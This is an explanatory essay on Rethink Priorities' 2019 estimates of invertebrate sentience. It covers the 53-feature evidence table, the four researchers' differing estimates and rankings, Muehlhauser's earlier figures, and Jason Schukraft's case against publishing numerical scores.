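# The 2019 Rethink Priorities estimates of invertebrate sentience, and Jason Schukraft's case against publishing them

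## The evidence gathered in 2018 and 2019, and the request for a score

"Opinion: Estimating Invertebrate Sentience" discusses how likely it is that octopuses, bees, worms and other invertebrates can feel anything. Four researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good), posted it on the movement's online forum on 7 November 2019. They disagreed about whether to publish numbers, so each wrote a separate part. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Hurford (later Peter Wildeford) gave numerical probabilities, Daniela R. Waldhorn ranked the animals in words, and Jason Schukraft argued that publishing numbers was premature. Rethink Priorities took no official position. Schukraft gave no numbers, but readers often attribute the published ones to Schukraft, and at least one bibliography cites the post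 as Schukraft (2019), with Schukraft as sole author.

In the 2019 project, "sentience" meant phenomenal consciousness, which is how philosophers of mind use the word. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Moral philosophers usually use "sentience" to mean the capacity for valenced experience, the part of conscious experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. An animal might conceivably see and smell without enjoying or minding anything, and it would then be phenomenally conscious with no valenced experience. The probability that an animal can suffer can therefore be no higher than its probability of sentience in the project's sense. Rethink Priorities set out its definition in a footnote to a June 2019 post on methods, and it is easy to miss because the same post presents the evidence as evidence about valenced experience.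 Schukraft's part of the November post also opens with three questions that do not distinguish between pleasure and pain, sentience, and phenomenal consciousness.

The probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Schukraft explained in the comments that sentience, as the team defined it, is all-or-nothing. A credence of 0.3 in crayfish sentience therefore means 30% confidence that crayfish are sentient, not that they are about a third as sentient as people.

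### The table of features

The project ran from May 2018 to June 2019, at 10 to 15 person-hours a week until November 2018 and 40 to 50 after that. The idea came partly from a long report on consciousness that Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2017 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser included a table of animals and traits, labelled it incomplete, and suggested that someone compile a proper reference work. The relevant science is scattered. A study of cockroach navigation may bear on whether cockroaches are conscious, but a search for "invertebrate welfare" will not find it.

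The team chose 53 features, which are bodily or behavioural traits that might count as evidence of sentience. Some are anatomical, such as nociceptors, the cells that detect potential damage to the body. Others concern reactions to harm, learning, feats such as tool use, trade-offs between competing motives, moods, responses to drugs, and navigation. The researchers then looked for each feature in 18 taxa, which are named biological groups at any level from a species to a kingdom.

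| Group | Taxa |
|---|---|
| Insects | honey bees (genus), ants (family), cockroaches (genus), fruit flies (species) |
| Other arthropods | crabs (infraorder), crayfish (family), spiders (order) |
| Other invertebrates | octopuses (family), sea hares (genus), earthworms (species), the roundworm *C. elegans* (species), moon jellyfish (genus) |
| Vertebrates, for comparison | humans, cows, chickens |
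| Non-animals, for comparison | plants, protists (mostly single-celled organisms with a cell nucleus), prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without one) |

The comparison groups are used to test the features. There is some evidence that plants learn by association, so a reader who is sure that plants feel nothing has reason to give less weight to the same ability in bees. Cows fail the mirror test, in which an animal has to use its reflection to notice a mark on its own body, so an ant's failure would be weak evidence against ants being conscious.

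For each taxon and feature, the researchers read the literature and, where they found direct evidence, chose one of four "credence buckets". "Likely no" covers credences from 0 to 25%, "lean no" 25 to 50%, "lean yes" 50 to 75% and "likely yes" 75 to 100%. "Unknown" means that the team found no evidence, direct or indirect. "Not observed" means that they found only indirect studies in which one would expect the feature to appear, and it had not. A few rows, such as lifespan and number of brain neurons, contain a figure or a short comment.

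A bucket indicates how likely a taxon is to have a feature, not how likely it is to be sentient or how much of the feature it has. For example, Stephen Topper and colleagues (2014) found that alcohol loosens inhibitions on movement and feeding in the roundworm *C. elegans*, much as it does in other animals, so the Rethink Priorities team counted the worm as affected by a recreational drug in a human-like way. But it thought the overall case for sentience was far weaker for roundworms than for octopuses or insects.

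The table pairs twelve invertebrate taxa with 53 features, making 636 pairings. Rethink Priorities found no evidence either way for 43.6% of them, and relatively strong evidence for or against the feature in 35.5%. All twelve taxa move away from harmful stimuli, but for half of them nobody had established whether they have nociceptors.

The choice of taxa creates another problem. The most influential earlier table, by Lynne Sneddon and colleagues (2014), had 17 features and seven very broad groups, one of them the insects, and a group got a tick for a feature if a single species in it had that feature. Schukraft objected that 17 insect species, each with only one feature and each with a different one, would fill the insect column with ticks. The project used narrower groups, which helps, but it kept the one-species rule, and where there was little research it used groups as broad as the spiders,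 an order of about 45,000 species. The plant column relies on a handful of plants that move unusually fast, such as the Venus flytrap. Schukraft's objection to the earlier table still holds for those columns, as the methods post more or less concedes.

The team had also started a spreadsheet to assess a few robots and AI programs on the same 53 features. They set it aside because it required too many subjective judgements and the method might not suit nonliving things.

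### One feature in three animals

One example of how an entry came about is "predator avoidance tradeoffs", a feature described in Rethink Priorities' *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 2*, which Schukraft wrote with contributions from Max Carpendale. An animal has to eat and avoid being eaten, and these needs sometimes conflict. If its response to danger shifts with its other needs, that is some evidence that it weighs these needs against each other, which may in turn be a sign of experience.

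Bright light exposes earthworms to predators that hunt by sight and to the risk of drying out. Pawandeep Sandhu and colleagues (2018) found that starved and half-starved worms would feed in bright light, while well-fed worms would not. William Gibson and colleagues (2015) passed a shadow over fruit flies, as a predator might, and the well-fed flies scattered while the starved ones went on eating. Barry Magee and Robert Elwood (2016) gave hermit crabs a mild electric shock, which normally drives them out of their shells. The crabs were much less likely to leave if they could smell a predator.

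Schukraft also gave a deflationary reading of these results. Nearly every animal has to balance starvation against predation, so natural selection would produce some flexible response whether or not the animal had any mental states. This seems a serious problem for the evidence from worms and flies, because hunger could produce their behavior just by raising the threshold at which a danger signal takes effect. The evidence from crabs is stronger, because a simple reflex to shock would fire regardless of the smell. Schukraft thought it natural to suppose that the crabs weigh the pain of the shock against fear of the predator, but a fixed rule of staying put at the smell of a predator would give the same result.

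Hermit crabs are also not true crabs, the group the table covers, so the finding applies to that column only by extension. An earlier experiment by Magee and Elwood (2013) used shore crabs, which are true crabs. Shore crabs prefer the dark, but when the dark chamber delivered shocks, more of them chose the bright one as the trials went on, and they chose it more quickly. This behavior belongs under a different feature, giving something up to avoid harm, and it is harder to explain as a reflex because the crabs had to learn it.

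Experiments like these were rare. The team found nothing for 76.7% of the invertebrate entries on motivational trade-offs and for about 60% of those on drug responses.

### What humans can do unconsciously

Alongside the 18 taxa, the table has a column for whether humans can display each feature without being conscious of it. Waldhorn (2019), in *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?*, explained the reasoning with the example of touching a hot stove. The hand jerks back because of a short loop of neurons through the spinal cord, while pain comes from a separate signal that travels up to the brain. Comatose patients will also pull back a leg when a doctor pinches it. So withdrawal from harm is, by itself, poor evidence that an animal feels pain.

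A trait is evidence of sentience only to the extent that sentient animals are more likely to have it than non-sentient ones. If the human nervous system can produce the trait without any experience, an animal that has no experiences could plausibly have it too. A "yes" in the human column therefore reduces the trait's value as evidence but does not eliminate it.

Rethink Priorities found that the features most likely to run unconsciously in humans were almost all the reactions to harm, except fighting back, and the simplest kinds of learning, such as classical conditioning and acquired taste aversion. These are also among the features most widespread in invertebrates, which is a problem for anyone who wants to assess sentience by counting features. Some more impressive features can also occur unconsciously. In laboratories, people addicted to cocaine prefer injections with doses too small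 to feel, yet deny having any preference, so an animal that keeps returning to a drug need not be enjoying it. Sleepwalkers can navigate and use tools, and in one documented case a sleepwalker drove a car, took a tyre iron from it and attacked a relative.

Waldhorn cautioned readers against reading too much into this. People occasionally drive in their sleep, but that does not make driving an unconscious activity, and a function that runs unconsciously in humans may still be conscious in another species with different needs. The human evidence also depends heavily on people's reports about their own minds, and several well-known experiments on unconscious influence have failed to replicate. Even so, the approach has support outside the project. In *Animal sentience*, the philosophers Browning and Birch also look to human research for ways to separate conscious from unconscious perception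 in animals, and they regard doing the same for feelings as a key priority.

### The request for a score

The table went up on the forum on 14 June 2019, and a reader soon asked for a "sentience score" for each animal. The reader wrote that it was hard to compare a cow with a bee in a digestible way, especially for an advocate with no scientific training. The reader proposed that an animal with "likely yes" in every row would score 1.0, and that answers closer to no would lower the score. Ideally, the important features would count for more.

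Without those weights, the sum would be badly wrong, because moving away from harm, which all the invertebrate taxa and even some plants do, would add as much to a bee's score as making trade-offs between competing motives. The team would also need a rule for features marked "unknown". Counting them as "no" penalises animals that nobody has studied, and leaving them out means comparing animals on different sets of features. The team had not assigned weights, a task the methods post describes as too ambitious for the time available. Its author expected that any weights the team could defend would have ranges too wide to be much use.

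Schukraft replied that a score would make the work easier to digest but would be extraordinarily hard to produce. The 53 features were not equally important, and the context in which an animal displayed one often changed how much it counted as evidence. Even a justified start would take a great deal of time and expert knowledge of biology, philosophy and neuroscience. Nobody could strictly calibrate the result either, since there is no outside check on subjective experience. Rethink Priorities was still considering publishing its best guesses. Schukraft worried that people would go straight to the numbers and skip everything else, and that scoring "sacrifices too much in the name of digestibility".

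Another reader accepted all of this but asked how anyone could use the research without some summary measure. This reader proposed that the team compile scores and share them only with advocates or researchers who had a specific purpose. Such people could then email the team in a few minutes rather than spend several hours deriving an equivalent estimate from the research. The reader recognised that the figures might leak out through citations. The team was split two to two on publishing, and the November post was the compromise.

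### The July 2019 cause profile

Before that post appeared, Schukraft drew practical conclusions from the research without giving a score. The July 2019 "cause profile" from Rethink Priorities assesses invertebrate welfare by its scale, how neglected it is and whether anyone can do much about it, the criteria effective altruists apply to any problem. Schukraft judged that there was "modest evidence" of sentience in some large groups of invertebrates, especially cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and arthropods (insects, crustaceans, spiders and their relatives).

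That judgement is based mostly on three case studies. Octopuses have around 500 million neurons and a central brain that integrates information from the senses. One of the main pieces of evidence for crustaceans is an experiment in which Pascal Fossat and colleagues (2014) gave crayfish electric shocks unconnected with light. The crayfish then avoided light, but stopped avoiding it after an injection of chlordiazepoxide, a drug for human anxiety. For social insects, the evidence includes an experiment in which Clint Perry and Andrew Barron (2013) rewarded honey bees with sugar for right answers, punished them with bitter quinine for wrong ones, and let them skip trials. The bees skipped hard trials more often, and on average did better as a result.

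The argument for acting on such evidence depends more on the number of animals than on confidence. In a footnote, Schukraft took 10 quintillion (10^19) arthropods and supposed, for the sake of argument, a credence of only 1% that their experiences matter morally. The 1% was deliberately low and not his own estimate. It leaves the equivalent of 100 quadrillion arthropods. He then adjusted for moral weight, meaning how much one animal's interests count compared with another's. If weight follows neuron count, an arthropod with 100,000 neurons counts for a thousandth of a rodent-like animal with 100 million. The result is 100 trillion rodent-equivalents, compared with probably no more than a trillion birds. With a credence a hundred times lower, the total would still be a trillion.

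There is more reason to doubt the population figure than the credence. The most widely cited count of the world's insects was nearly 60 years old and was extrapolated from the insects on one English farm. Schukraft warned that such estimates could be several orders of magnitude too high or too low.

Schukraft estimated that the effective altruism movement spent between $150,000 and $300,000 a year on invertebrates, less than 1% of what it spent on animals. The profile recommends a larger share but not tens of millions of dollars, because too few people worked on the subject to use that much and nobody knew which interventions would help. It recommends spending the extra money mainly on research: better population counts, studies of whether stressed animals will choose to take anti-anxiety drugs, and new columns in the table for animals that people farm or eat, such as shrimp, snails and silkworms.

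## Four answers to one question, November 2019

During the project, Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues repeatedly discussed whether to publish probabilities but stayed split two to two. They settled on letting each of them explain their own view, and add estimates if they wished, in an opinion piece to appear several months after the main work. In a footnote, they cited opinion articles in the scientific journal *PNAS* as precedents.

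The four disagreed less than the two-to-two split suggests. Waldhorn thought the field was too immature for informative numbers but ready for a ranking. Davis gave numbers but was "very uncertain" about the value of doing so. Schukraft gave no numbers, but wrote that octopuses, squid and cuttlefish were clearly the best candidates for consciousness among invertebrates. He also thought the evidence was much stronger for social insects and decapod crustaceans (crabs, crayfish, shrimp and their relatives) than for jellyfish, earthworms or roundworms.

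Waldhorn's verdicts and Davis's ranges cover all 18 taxa:

| Taxon | Waldhorn: are they conscious? | Davis: probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | 99.99% to about 100% |
| Cows | Very probably yes | 60–95% |
| Chickens | Very probably yes | 50–90% |
| Octopuses | Very probably yes | 30–90% |
| Crabs, crayfish | Probably yes | 5–60% |
| Fruit flies | Probably yes | 5–50% |
| Honey bees | Probably yes | 2–50% |
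| Ants, spiders, cockroaches | Possibly yes | 2–50% |
| Sea hares | Possibly no | about 0.001% to 5% |
| Earthworms | Probably no | about 0.001% to 20% |
| *C. elegans*, moon jellyfish | Probably no | under 1% |
| Plants, protists, prokaryotes | Very probably no | about 0% (at most 0.000001%) |

Waldhorn and Davis ranked the animals in nearly the same order but disagreed about how likely they are to be sentient. Waldhorn answered "probably yes" for crabs, crayfish, fruit flies and honey bees, while most or all of Davis's range for each of them was below 50%. They also disagreed about sea hares, which are large marine slugs. Waldhorn ranked them above earthworms, but Davis's range reached only 5% for sea hares, with a best guess under 1%, compared with 20% for earthworms.

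### Waldhorn's categories

Waldhorn wrote criteria for each of the six categories so that others could apply them to new evidence or to other animals. The steps between categories are not equal, and the evidence for two animals in the same category can differ in strength.

The criteria start with features that, on Waldhorn's reading of the experts, seem necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Some are anatomical: nociceptors, a central place where the nervous system combines information, a structure that functions like the vertebrate midbrain, and receptors similar to opioid receptors. Others are behaviors, such as fighting back or avoiding a source of harm for more than a day. Waldhorn then looked for signs of flexibility and emotion, including trade-offs between motives, tool use, mood-like states, human-like responses to drugs, and learning more complex than simple association.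 For the top two categories, Waldhorn also considered whether prominent scientists and philosophers thought the animal might be conscious. Their opinions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they have mostly read the same studies.

Octopuses were the only invertebrates that Waldhorn rated "very probably yes". European Union law on animal experiments already protected them, and the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, a 2012 statement about animal minds, lists them among the animals with the brain structures and chemistry needed for consciousness. Waldhorn noted that some of the behavioral evidence is open to dispute. Octopuses carry coconut shells to use as shelters, which people often count as tool use, but Schnell and Clayton (2019) argued that nobody can rule out simpler explanations without controlled experiments.

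For "probably yes", Waldhorn accepted the same kinds of evidence in smaller amounts, or evidence that was recent or that might reflect automatic responses. Crabs and crayfish qualified because of research suggesting that they can feel pain. Fruit flies behave less flexibly than bees or crabs, but Waldhorn was impressed by a study in which Khuong and colleagues (2019) reported that flies have chronic pain long after an injury has healed. (A lasting change in how a fly reacts to harm need not involve any feeling, so this evidence is weaker than the word "pain" makes it sound.)

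Honey bees were in the same category because of their learning, social life and communication, despite little evidence that they have a pain system. The verdict could be right, since an animal could be conscious without feeling pain. But it fits awkwardly with the criteria, which list the parts of a pain system first, as apparently necessary.

Ants, spiders and cockroaches, all rated "possibly yes", have much the same gap in the evidence about pain. Waldhorn warned that limited evidence of the relevant anatomy is different from evidence that the anatomy is missing. Cockroaches had the weakest case of the three. Bees rank above them all because there is more evidence of complex behavior in bees, which may be partly because so many people study them.

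Sea hares are the only animals rated "possibly no". They learn by association, and their behavior is flexible in some studies and very rigid in others. The label is a little odd, since Waldhorn's description of the category includes more positive than negative evidence of sentience. It makes sense for someone who starts out doubtful and finds the positive evidence too weak to change their mind.

Among the animals rated "probably no", earthworms had a slightly stronger case for sentience than the others because their nervous system is relatively complex. Scientists have done little research on whether earthworms are sentient, because few people expect them to be. A lack of research can't explain the weak evidence for *C. elegans*, which is one of the most studied animals in biology and reacts to harm in simple, stereotyped ways. Moon jellyfish have a net of nerves but no central structure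 that brings information together.

Waldhorn put no numbers on these words. Duffy had to assign some for a later Rethink Priorities model, and its documentation, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, uses 65 to 90% for "probably yes" and 10 to 35% for "probably no". With those ranges, Waldhorn's probabilities of sentience for roundworms and jellyfish would be at least ten times Davis's, but Waldhorn may have meant something much lower.

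### Davis's ranges and the mouse with a severed spine

Davis published figures mainly to show readers what he believed and how the project had affected it. He did not want others to use them as placeholders in their calculations. He wrote that putting his point estimates straight into a cost-effectiveness analysis was "probably foolhardy" and that using the ranges would be only somewhat better.

He urged caution because he was not an expert on consciousness or on any of the animals, he doubted that his estimates were well calibrated, and some of his best guesses were unstable. So little was known about many of the invertebrates that any number was largely a forecast of what future studies would find. He thought the order of the animals was more informative than the figures. He warned against applying a figure to other animals, even within the same genus or family, or reading it as a moral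 weight.

Some of the evidence surprised him, particularly responses to drugs, certain cases of tool use and long-lasting changes due to learning. He had not written down his probabilities at the start, but he suspected they had risen for octopuses, honey bees, ants, cockroaches and fruit flies. His probabilities for cows and chickens had hardly changed, since the project had taught him little about those animals.

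Davis was most surprised by how widespread simple learning is. Nearly all the taxa, including single-celled organisms, showed some form of conditioning. So did parts of animals cut off from the brain, such as the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. Davis acknowledged that this could be weak evidence that sentience is widespread, but he concluded that such learning is not very impressive and largely ignored it when he considered the case for sentience.

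Abraham Rowe, a reader, asked Davis why he had given simple learning less weight as evidence of sentience. Davis replied with an extreme example. If you think some behavior may indicate sentience and then discover that rocks do it, you could decide that rocks may be sentient, or you could give the behavior less weight. Davis did the latter with simple learning because he was already confident that protists, plants and the lower half of the mouse feel nothing.

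The argument depends on that confidence, and some people would question it in the case of the mouse. A nervous system might contain "hidden qualia", experiences that the person or animal as a whole cannot report. If so, processes that look unconscious in humans might be conscious. Davis's table gives this possibility a range of about 0.00001% to 5% in humans. Someone who thought it much more likely would have less reason to dismiss what the mouse's lower body can learn.

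Davis added the qualification that a simple behavior might be a precondition for one that is stronger evidence of sentience. The simple behavior's absence would then count against sentience, while its presence alone might not be relevant. Another reader, posting as MichaelA, disagreed, pointing out that if the absence of a behavior is evidence against sentience, its presence must be evidence for it, however weak.

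The arithmetic partly supports both of them. Suppose an animal has a 30% chance of being sentient, 95% of such animals can learn by association, and no animal without that ability is sentient. Finding that the animal cannot learn this way would reduce its chance to zero, while finding that it can would raise its chance only to about 32% (30% divided by 0.95). So MichaelA was right about the logic, but ignoring an ability that nearly every organism has makes little difference to the result.

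Davis's figures for plants, protists and prokaryotes are far more precise than the reasoning behind them. He wrote that if any of these groups were sentient, more or less everything he understood about sentience would be wrong. He could not tell whether the chance of that was one in ten thousand, one in a million or one in a hundred billion, and he treated it as zero for practical purposes. One in ten thousand is 10,000 times the highest figure he gave for any of the three groups.

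### Hurford's before and after

Hurford was readier to publish. He thought the team owed readers the clearest possible takeaways, with warnings attached, and that numbers would make disagreements more precise. Like Davis, he disclaimed expertise and had no particular reason to think his probabilities well calibrated. He gave two sets, for what he believed before the research and after it. These are some of them:

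| Taxon | Before (reconstructed) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | 10% | 30% |
| Sea hares | 5% | 5% |
| Moon jellyfish | 5% | under 3% |
| *C. elegans* | under 5% | under 2% |
| Plants, protists, prokaryotes | under 5% | under 1% |

He had not recorded any probabilities at the time, so the "before" column is his later estimate of what he would have said. People who have changed their minds do not reliably remember their old opinions, so the threefold rise for fruit flies may be larger or smaller than the real change.

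The direction of the changes fits his explanation. He had come to think that many invertebrates were much more sophisticated than he had assumed, and he found it hard to name an ability that cows and chickens have but honey bees lack. He had also become more confident that a clear line separates honey bees from plants. Plants had impressed him, but his reading had shown him how different their abilities are from those of invertebrates, and how much complex-looking behavior can probably occur without consciousness.

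He gave the most weight to centralized information processing, learning that depends on context, learning from others, long-term changes in behavior, flexible tool use and play. He gave neuron count less weight than he once had, though he still thought it plausible that having more neurons makes consciousness somewhat more likely.

He kept his figures for invertebrates down partly because he saw a substantial chance that the papers the team cited were biased toward startling, publishable conclusions. He also thought that a fundamental theory of consciousness might one day lead him to put much less weight on behavior. And he still gave some credence to his original intuition that invertebrates, which are only distantly related to humans, are not very sophisticated.

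### Muehlhauser's figures from 2017

Hurford's precedent for publishing numbers was the *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser 2017), which gives two probabilities for each of several animals and one computer program. The first is the probability that it is conscious as Muehlhauser loosely defined the term, using human experience as the example. The second is the probability that it has any consciousness of a sort he would care about morally, which he suspected was a slightly broader category.

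| | Consciousness, defined by human example | Consciousness he would care about morally |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | over 99% | over 99% |
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% |
| Cows | 75% | 80% |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Fruit flies | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% |
| AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go) | under 5% | under 5% |

Muehlhauser started with his intuitions instead of calculating these figures, then asked himself what was influencing those intuitions. He identified four factors: how long ago the animal's ancestors diverged from ours, how much its brain resembles a human brain, how sophisticated its behavior appears, and how many neurons it has. Writing them down led him to adjust the figures a little. The evidence is flimsy in places. He could not find a neuron count for Gazami crabs, for example, so he guessed that they have about as many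 as a lobster.

Muehlhauser called his numbers "made-up" and doubted that anyone's judgments on the subject were well calibrated. He published them because he thought his decisions, such as treating fish differently from rocks, already implied something like probabilities. He also imagined a bet on whether any fish are conscious, to be settled by a poll of leading scientists 40 years later. If offered 100-to-1 odds, he would bet that some are, so his probability had to be above 1%. Publishing a number, even an unjustified one, also gives other people something definite to argue with.

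The 2019 figures are close to Muehlhauser's for cows and chickens but tend to be higher for invertebrates. His 7% for crabs is near the bottom of Davis's range. Hurford, by his own reconstruction, started at the same 10% as Muehlhauser for fruit flies, and he ended up at 30%. One likely reason for the higher figures is that two of Muehlhauser's four factors directly measure similarity to humans, which counts against any invertebrate, while the Rethink Priorities team had spent a year reading about what invertebrates can do.

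Muehlhauser and Hurford were both skeptical of published studies, but this affected their estimates differently. Muehlhauser said his skepticism moved his estimates toward the figure he would give if he knew nothing, around 50%. This lowered his probability for chimpanzees and raised it for crabs. Hurford doubted the positive findings on invertebrates, so his skepticism only lowered his estimates.

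The estimates also don't all concern quite the same claim. Muehlhauser thought consciousness has a fuzzy boundary, as life does, while the 2019 team treated sentience as all-or-nothing. Max Carpendale said in the comments that some people believe in a large gray area of "sort of" sentience that might include most invertebrates. Schukraft replied that being unable to tell whether an animal is sentient does not make it partly sentient. He accepted that there might be no fact about whether some animals are sentient on some theories, which reduce sentience to a loose cluster of brain features.

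### Questions about ranges, chickens and roundworms

If sentience is all-or-nothing and a probability already expresses uncertainty, it is unclear what a range of probabilities adds. Michael St. Jules, a frequent commenter on the forum, suggested that the range could describe the share of species in a group that are sentient, or show how far new evidence might move the estimate.

Davis's answer was closer to the latter. His ranges covered the probabilities he considered reasonable given current evidence and the evidence he expected in future. He had considered giving 90% intervals, meaning ranges he was 90% sure of, but was not confident enough to think this would help. (Duffy later treated the ends of his ranges as roughly the ends of 90% intervals anyway.)

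Nuño Sempere, another reader, suggested expressing the same idea more clearly by asking researchers what probability they expect to hold after another 1,000 hours of research. Three people might all say 45% today. One expects to end up between 42% and 47%, another thinks 30% and 70% equally likely, and the third has no idea. All three should accept the same bet now, but further research would be worth much more to the last two. Schukraft called this a useful strategy. Sempere's question would have made Davis's range of 5 to 60% for crabs much easier to interpret.

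St. Jules was also surprised that the figures for chickens and cows were not higher. He pointed to play, parenting, friendships with particular individuals and perhaps something like grief, and found it hard to imagine that an animal could form such attachments without being sentient. Hurford, whose figure for both was about 80%, agreed that the evidence looked compelling. But he thought very complex behavior might be able to arise without consciousness in some way nobody had yet discovered. He gave the example of OpenAI programs that had learned to use tools and were presumably not conscious.

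That doubt applies to chimpanzees too, and St. Jules asked why their figure was higher. Hurford cited their more human-like brains, greater cognitive sophistication and more complex social behavior. These correspond to two of Muehlhauser's four factors, similarity to the human brain and sophistication of behavior. Hurford's colleague Schukraft did not share his doubts about farm animals. Schukraft told St. Jules that he was "very confident" that cows, pigs, dogs, rats and apes are sentient and can feel pleasure and pain.

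St. Jules kept posting research that might change the figures. In February 2020 he cited an experiment by Cwyn Solvi and colleagues in which bumble bees learned to tell cubes from spheres by sight alone, and could then tell them apart by touch in the dark. Bees that learned the shapes by touch could also tell them apart by sight. This suggests that a bee stores an object's shape in a form that more than one sense can use, which is a much stronger sign of central processing than simple conditioning is. But the table covers honey bees, and Davis had warned against this kind of extrapolation.

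St. Jules also listed evidence on the other side. Shelley Adamo had argued that insects process signals of harm largely in two separate brain areas, with little sign of the kind of connecting network that human pain seems to require. Key and Brown had argued that molluscs, including octopuses, lack the brain circuits to monitor their own processing, which would mean that even the octopus figures are too high.

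The bluntest objection came from a reader posting as utilitarian01, who called a probability of 1% or less for *C. elegans* "crazy overconfidence" and argued that the worm's nociceptors are surely a good sign of pain. Waldhorn, who had not given a probability, replied that nociceptors are not a good indicator by themselves. Unless they connect to a structure that integrates information, they may only trigger reflexes, as happens in the human spinal cord. *C. elegans* does not seem to have a region that combines sensory and motor information. It escapes heat in a stereotyped way, and there is little sign that it makes trade-offs or learns to avoid harm in the long term.

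This is a good answer about nociceptors, but it does not address the charge of overconfidence. It assumes that consciousness requires a certain kind of central processing, and nobody knows that it does. If you give a 5% chance to theories on which almost any nervous system is conscious, your probability for the worm cannot be much below 5%, however simple its behavior. Muehlhauser found it hard to imagine how the worm's 302 neurons could produce consciousness, but thought such simple theories deserved some weight because a number of scholars hold them. To stay under 1%, as Davis did, you have to be almost certain that those scholars are wrong.

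## Schukraft's argument against publishing numbers, and the replies

Schukraft starts his part of the November post by Waldhorn and colleagues with the case for wanting numbers. If you know how likely crayfish are to be sentient and how many crayfish there are, you can multiply the two to get an expected number of sentient crayfish. Doing this for every group gives you a starting point for dividing a limited budget among them. He also thought that anyone working directly on invertebrate sentience should record their own probabilities from time to time, to see how they change.

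Schukraft objected only to publishing the numbers, and only for the time being. In June he had told the reader who asked for a score that nobody could yet justify one, and that nobody could strictly calibrate it. In November he added that without a clear method, others would find it hard to criticize or improve the scores. Someone who thinks Davis's 5 to 60% for crabs is too low, for example, has no step in a calculation to dispute.

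Schukraft expected his own estimates to be better than the average effective altruist's, but he doubted that publishing them would leave the movement better informed. He thought that scores for narrow groups of animals would not be very useful, that readers would pay them too much attention, and that publishing them might damage Rethink Priorities' standing with scientists. He called the potential harm slight but not negligible, and thought the benefit too small to outweigh it.

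### What a credence in sentience measures

In the comments, Abraham Rowe asked what the percentages meant, since an animal either has valenced experience or doesn't, and the true figure should therefore be 0 or 1. He wondered whether the numbers described how the authors would bet, or combined their confidence in their method with its findings. If a figure reflects only one method, readers should combine it with other evidence, including their own intuitions. If it already reflects all the evidence, doing so would count some of that evidence twice.

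Schukraft replied that the figures were credences in the statement that an animal is sentient. Philosophers often explain credences in terms of bets, though he noted that this has well-known problems. He added that calling a number a credence does not settle how someone should arrive at it. One person might rely entirely on intuition and another might ignore it. This supports his case against publishing, because two people who both report 30% for crayfish may have reached that figure in completely different ways, and readers would need their reasons to learn anything about crayfish.

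Multiplying a credence by a population also assumes that each animal is either sentient or not. Max Carpendale's gray area between the two would undermine that assumption. Schukraft defended it by distinguishing sentience from things that come in degrees, such as how intense experiences are and how much detail the senses register. But he made an exception for some "cluster" theories, and if one of those is right, more research might never move a credence of 0.3 toward 0 or 1.

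### Narrow groups and broad interventions

A project to help invertebrates is very unlikely to target only *Drosophila melanogaster*, the fruit fly in the table, and would more likely affect insects in general. Schukraft argued that a score for the fruit fly would therefore be little help unless you knew how far it applied to other insects, and working that out would take far more data than the team had.

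Even a sound score for a broad group would leave out moral weight. Schukraft gave a hypothetical example in which eusocial insects (those that live in organized colonies, such as ants and honey bees) have a 25% chance of being sentient and birds have a 95% chance. He argued that you still could not choose between helping the insects and helping the birds unless you knew roughly how many days of insect life are worth one day of bird life.

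That is true, but the probabilities still narrow the choice. Suppose the same money could improve a day of life for 1,000 insects or for one bird. On Schukraft's illustrative figures, helping the insects is better if an insect's day is worth more than about 1/260 of a bird's. If the probability that insects are sentient were a tenth as high, at 2.5%, the threshold would be about 1/26. A tenfold error in the probability therefore affects the comparison as much as a tenfold error in the moral weight.

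For insects, though, moral weight is probably the larger uncertainty. Davis's range for honey bees, 2 to 50%, spans a factor of 25. In the July cause profile, weighting animals by neuron count instead of equally made an arthropod count for a thousandth as much as a rodent.

### Schukraft's own view of the animals

Schukraft did think the evidence justified the rough order he gave, from coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) through decapods and eusocial insects down to worms and jellyfish. He saw basically no reason to think that plants, protists or prokaryotes are sentient. If they are, he wrote, our best theories of consciousness are "radically mistaken".

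This ranking includes animals that are not in the table, which covers octopuses but not squid, crayfish but not lobsters, and honey bees but not wasps. If Schukraft could extend a ranking to animals outside the table, Davis could presumably have extended his ranges to them by making the ranges wider. Schukraft was not inconsistent, because a rough ranking needs less evidence than a probability. But his worry about generalizing applies to any judgment about a broad group, whether or not it is expressed as a number.

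In a later forum comment, Schukraft replied to a reader who had asked whether believing in invertebrate sentience should make us take sentience in plants or robots more seriously. He said it depends on why you believe in invertebrate sentience. If your reason is panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, you should include plants and robots. If you think consciousness comes from integrating information, you have to ask how much information plants and robots integrate.

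Schukraft's own reasoning was evolutionary. He assumed that sentience has a biological function and that mammals are sentient. If we can work out what sentience does for mammals, and other animals show analogous behavior, we may infer that they are sentient too, unless there is evidence against it. He had moved toward thinking that arthropods and coleoid cephalopods are sentient, mostly because their behavior was far more complex than he had realized.

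The difficult step is working out what sentience does for mammals, because complex behavior alone does not show that experience helps produce it, as sleepwalking illustrates. The comment also gives only the direction of a change in view, not the resulting probability. Someone who goes from 5% to 20% has moved toward thinking that insects are sentient but still thinks it unlikely. Schukraft does not appear to have published a probability for any invertebrate since then, and he later left the subject to work on AI governance at Open Philanthropy.

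### Numbers without their caveats

Schukraft thought numbers were tempting because they are so easy to use, and that "caveats don't fit into spreadsheets". Few serious estimates of invertebrate sentience existed, so he expected people to seize on these and attribute them to Rethink Priorities as a whole. He cared more about readers better understanding how complicated the subject is than about their credences matching his. Waldhorn similarly worried that estimates would oversimplify the problem and lead people to underestimate the need for research.

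Davis's upper limit for prokaryotes, 0.000001%, shows how this could go wrong, even though he treated it as zero in practice. In another comment, Schukraft gave rough populations of 5 million trillion trillion bacteria and 440 quintillion nematodes (roundworms). Multiplying the bacteria by Davis's upper limit gives 50 sextillion expected sentient bacteria, more than 100 times the number of nematodes alive. Unless bacteria had an extremely low moral weight, they would dominate any calculation that included them. Schukraft thought expected value calculations stop being a good guide at some point, but did not know where.

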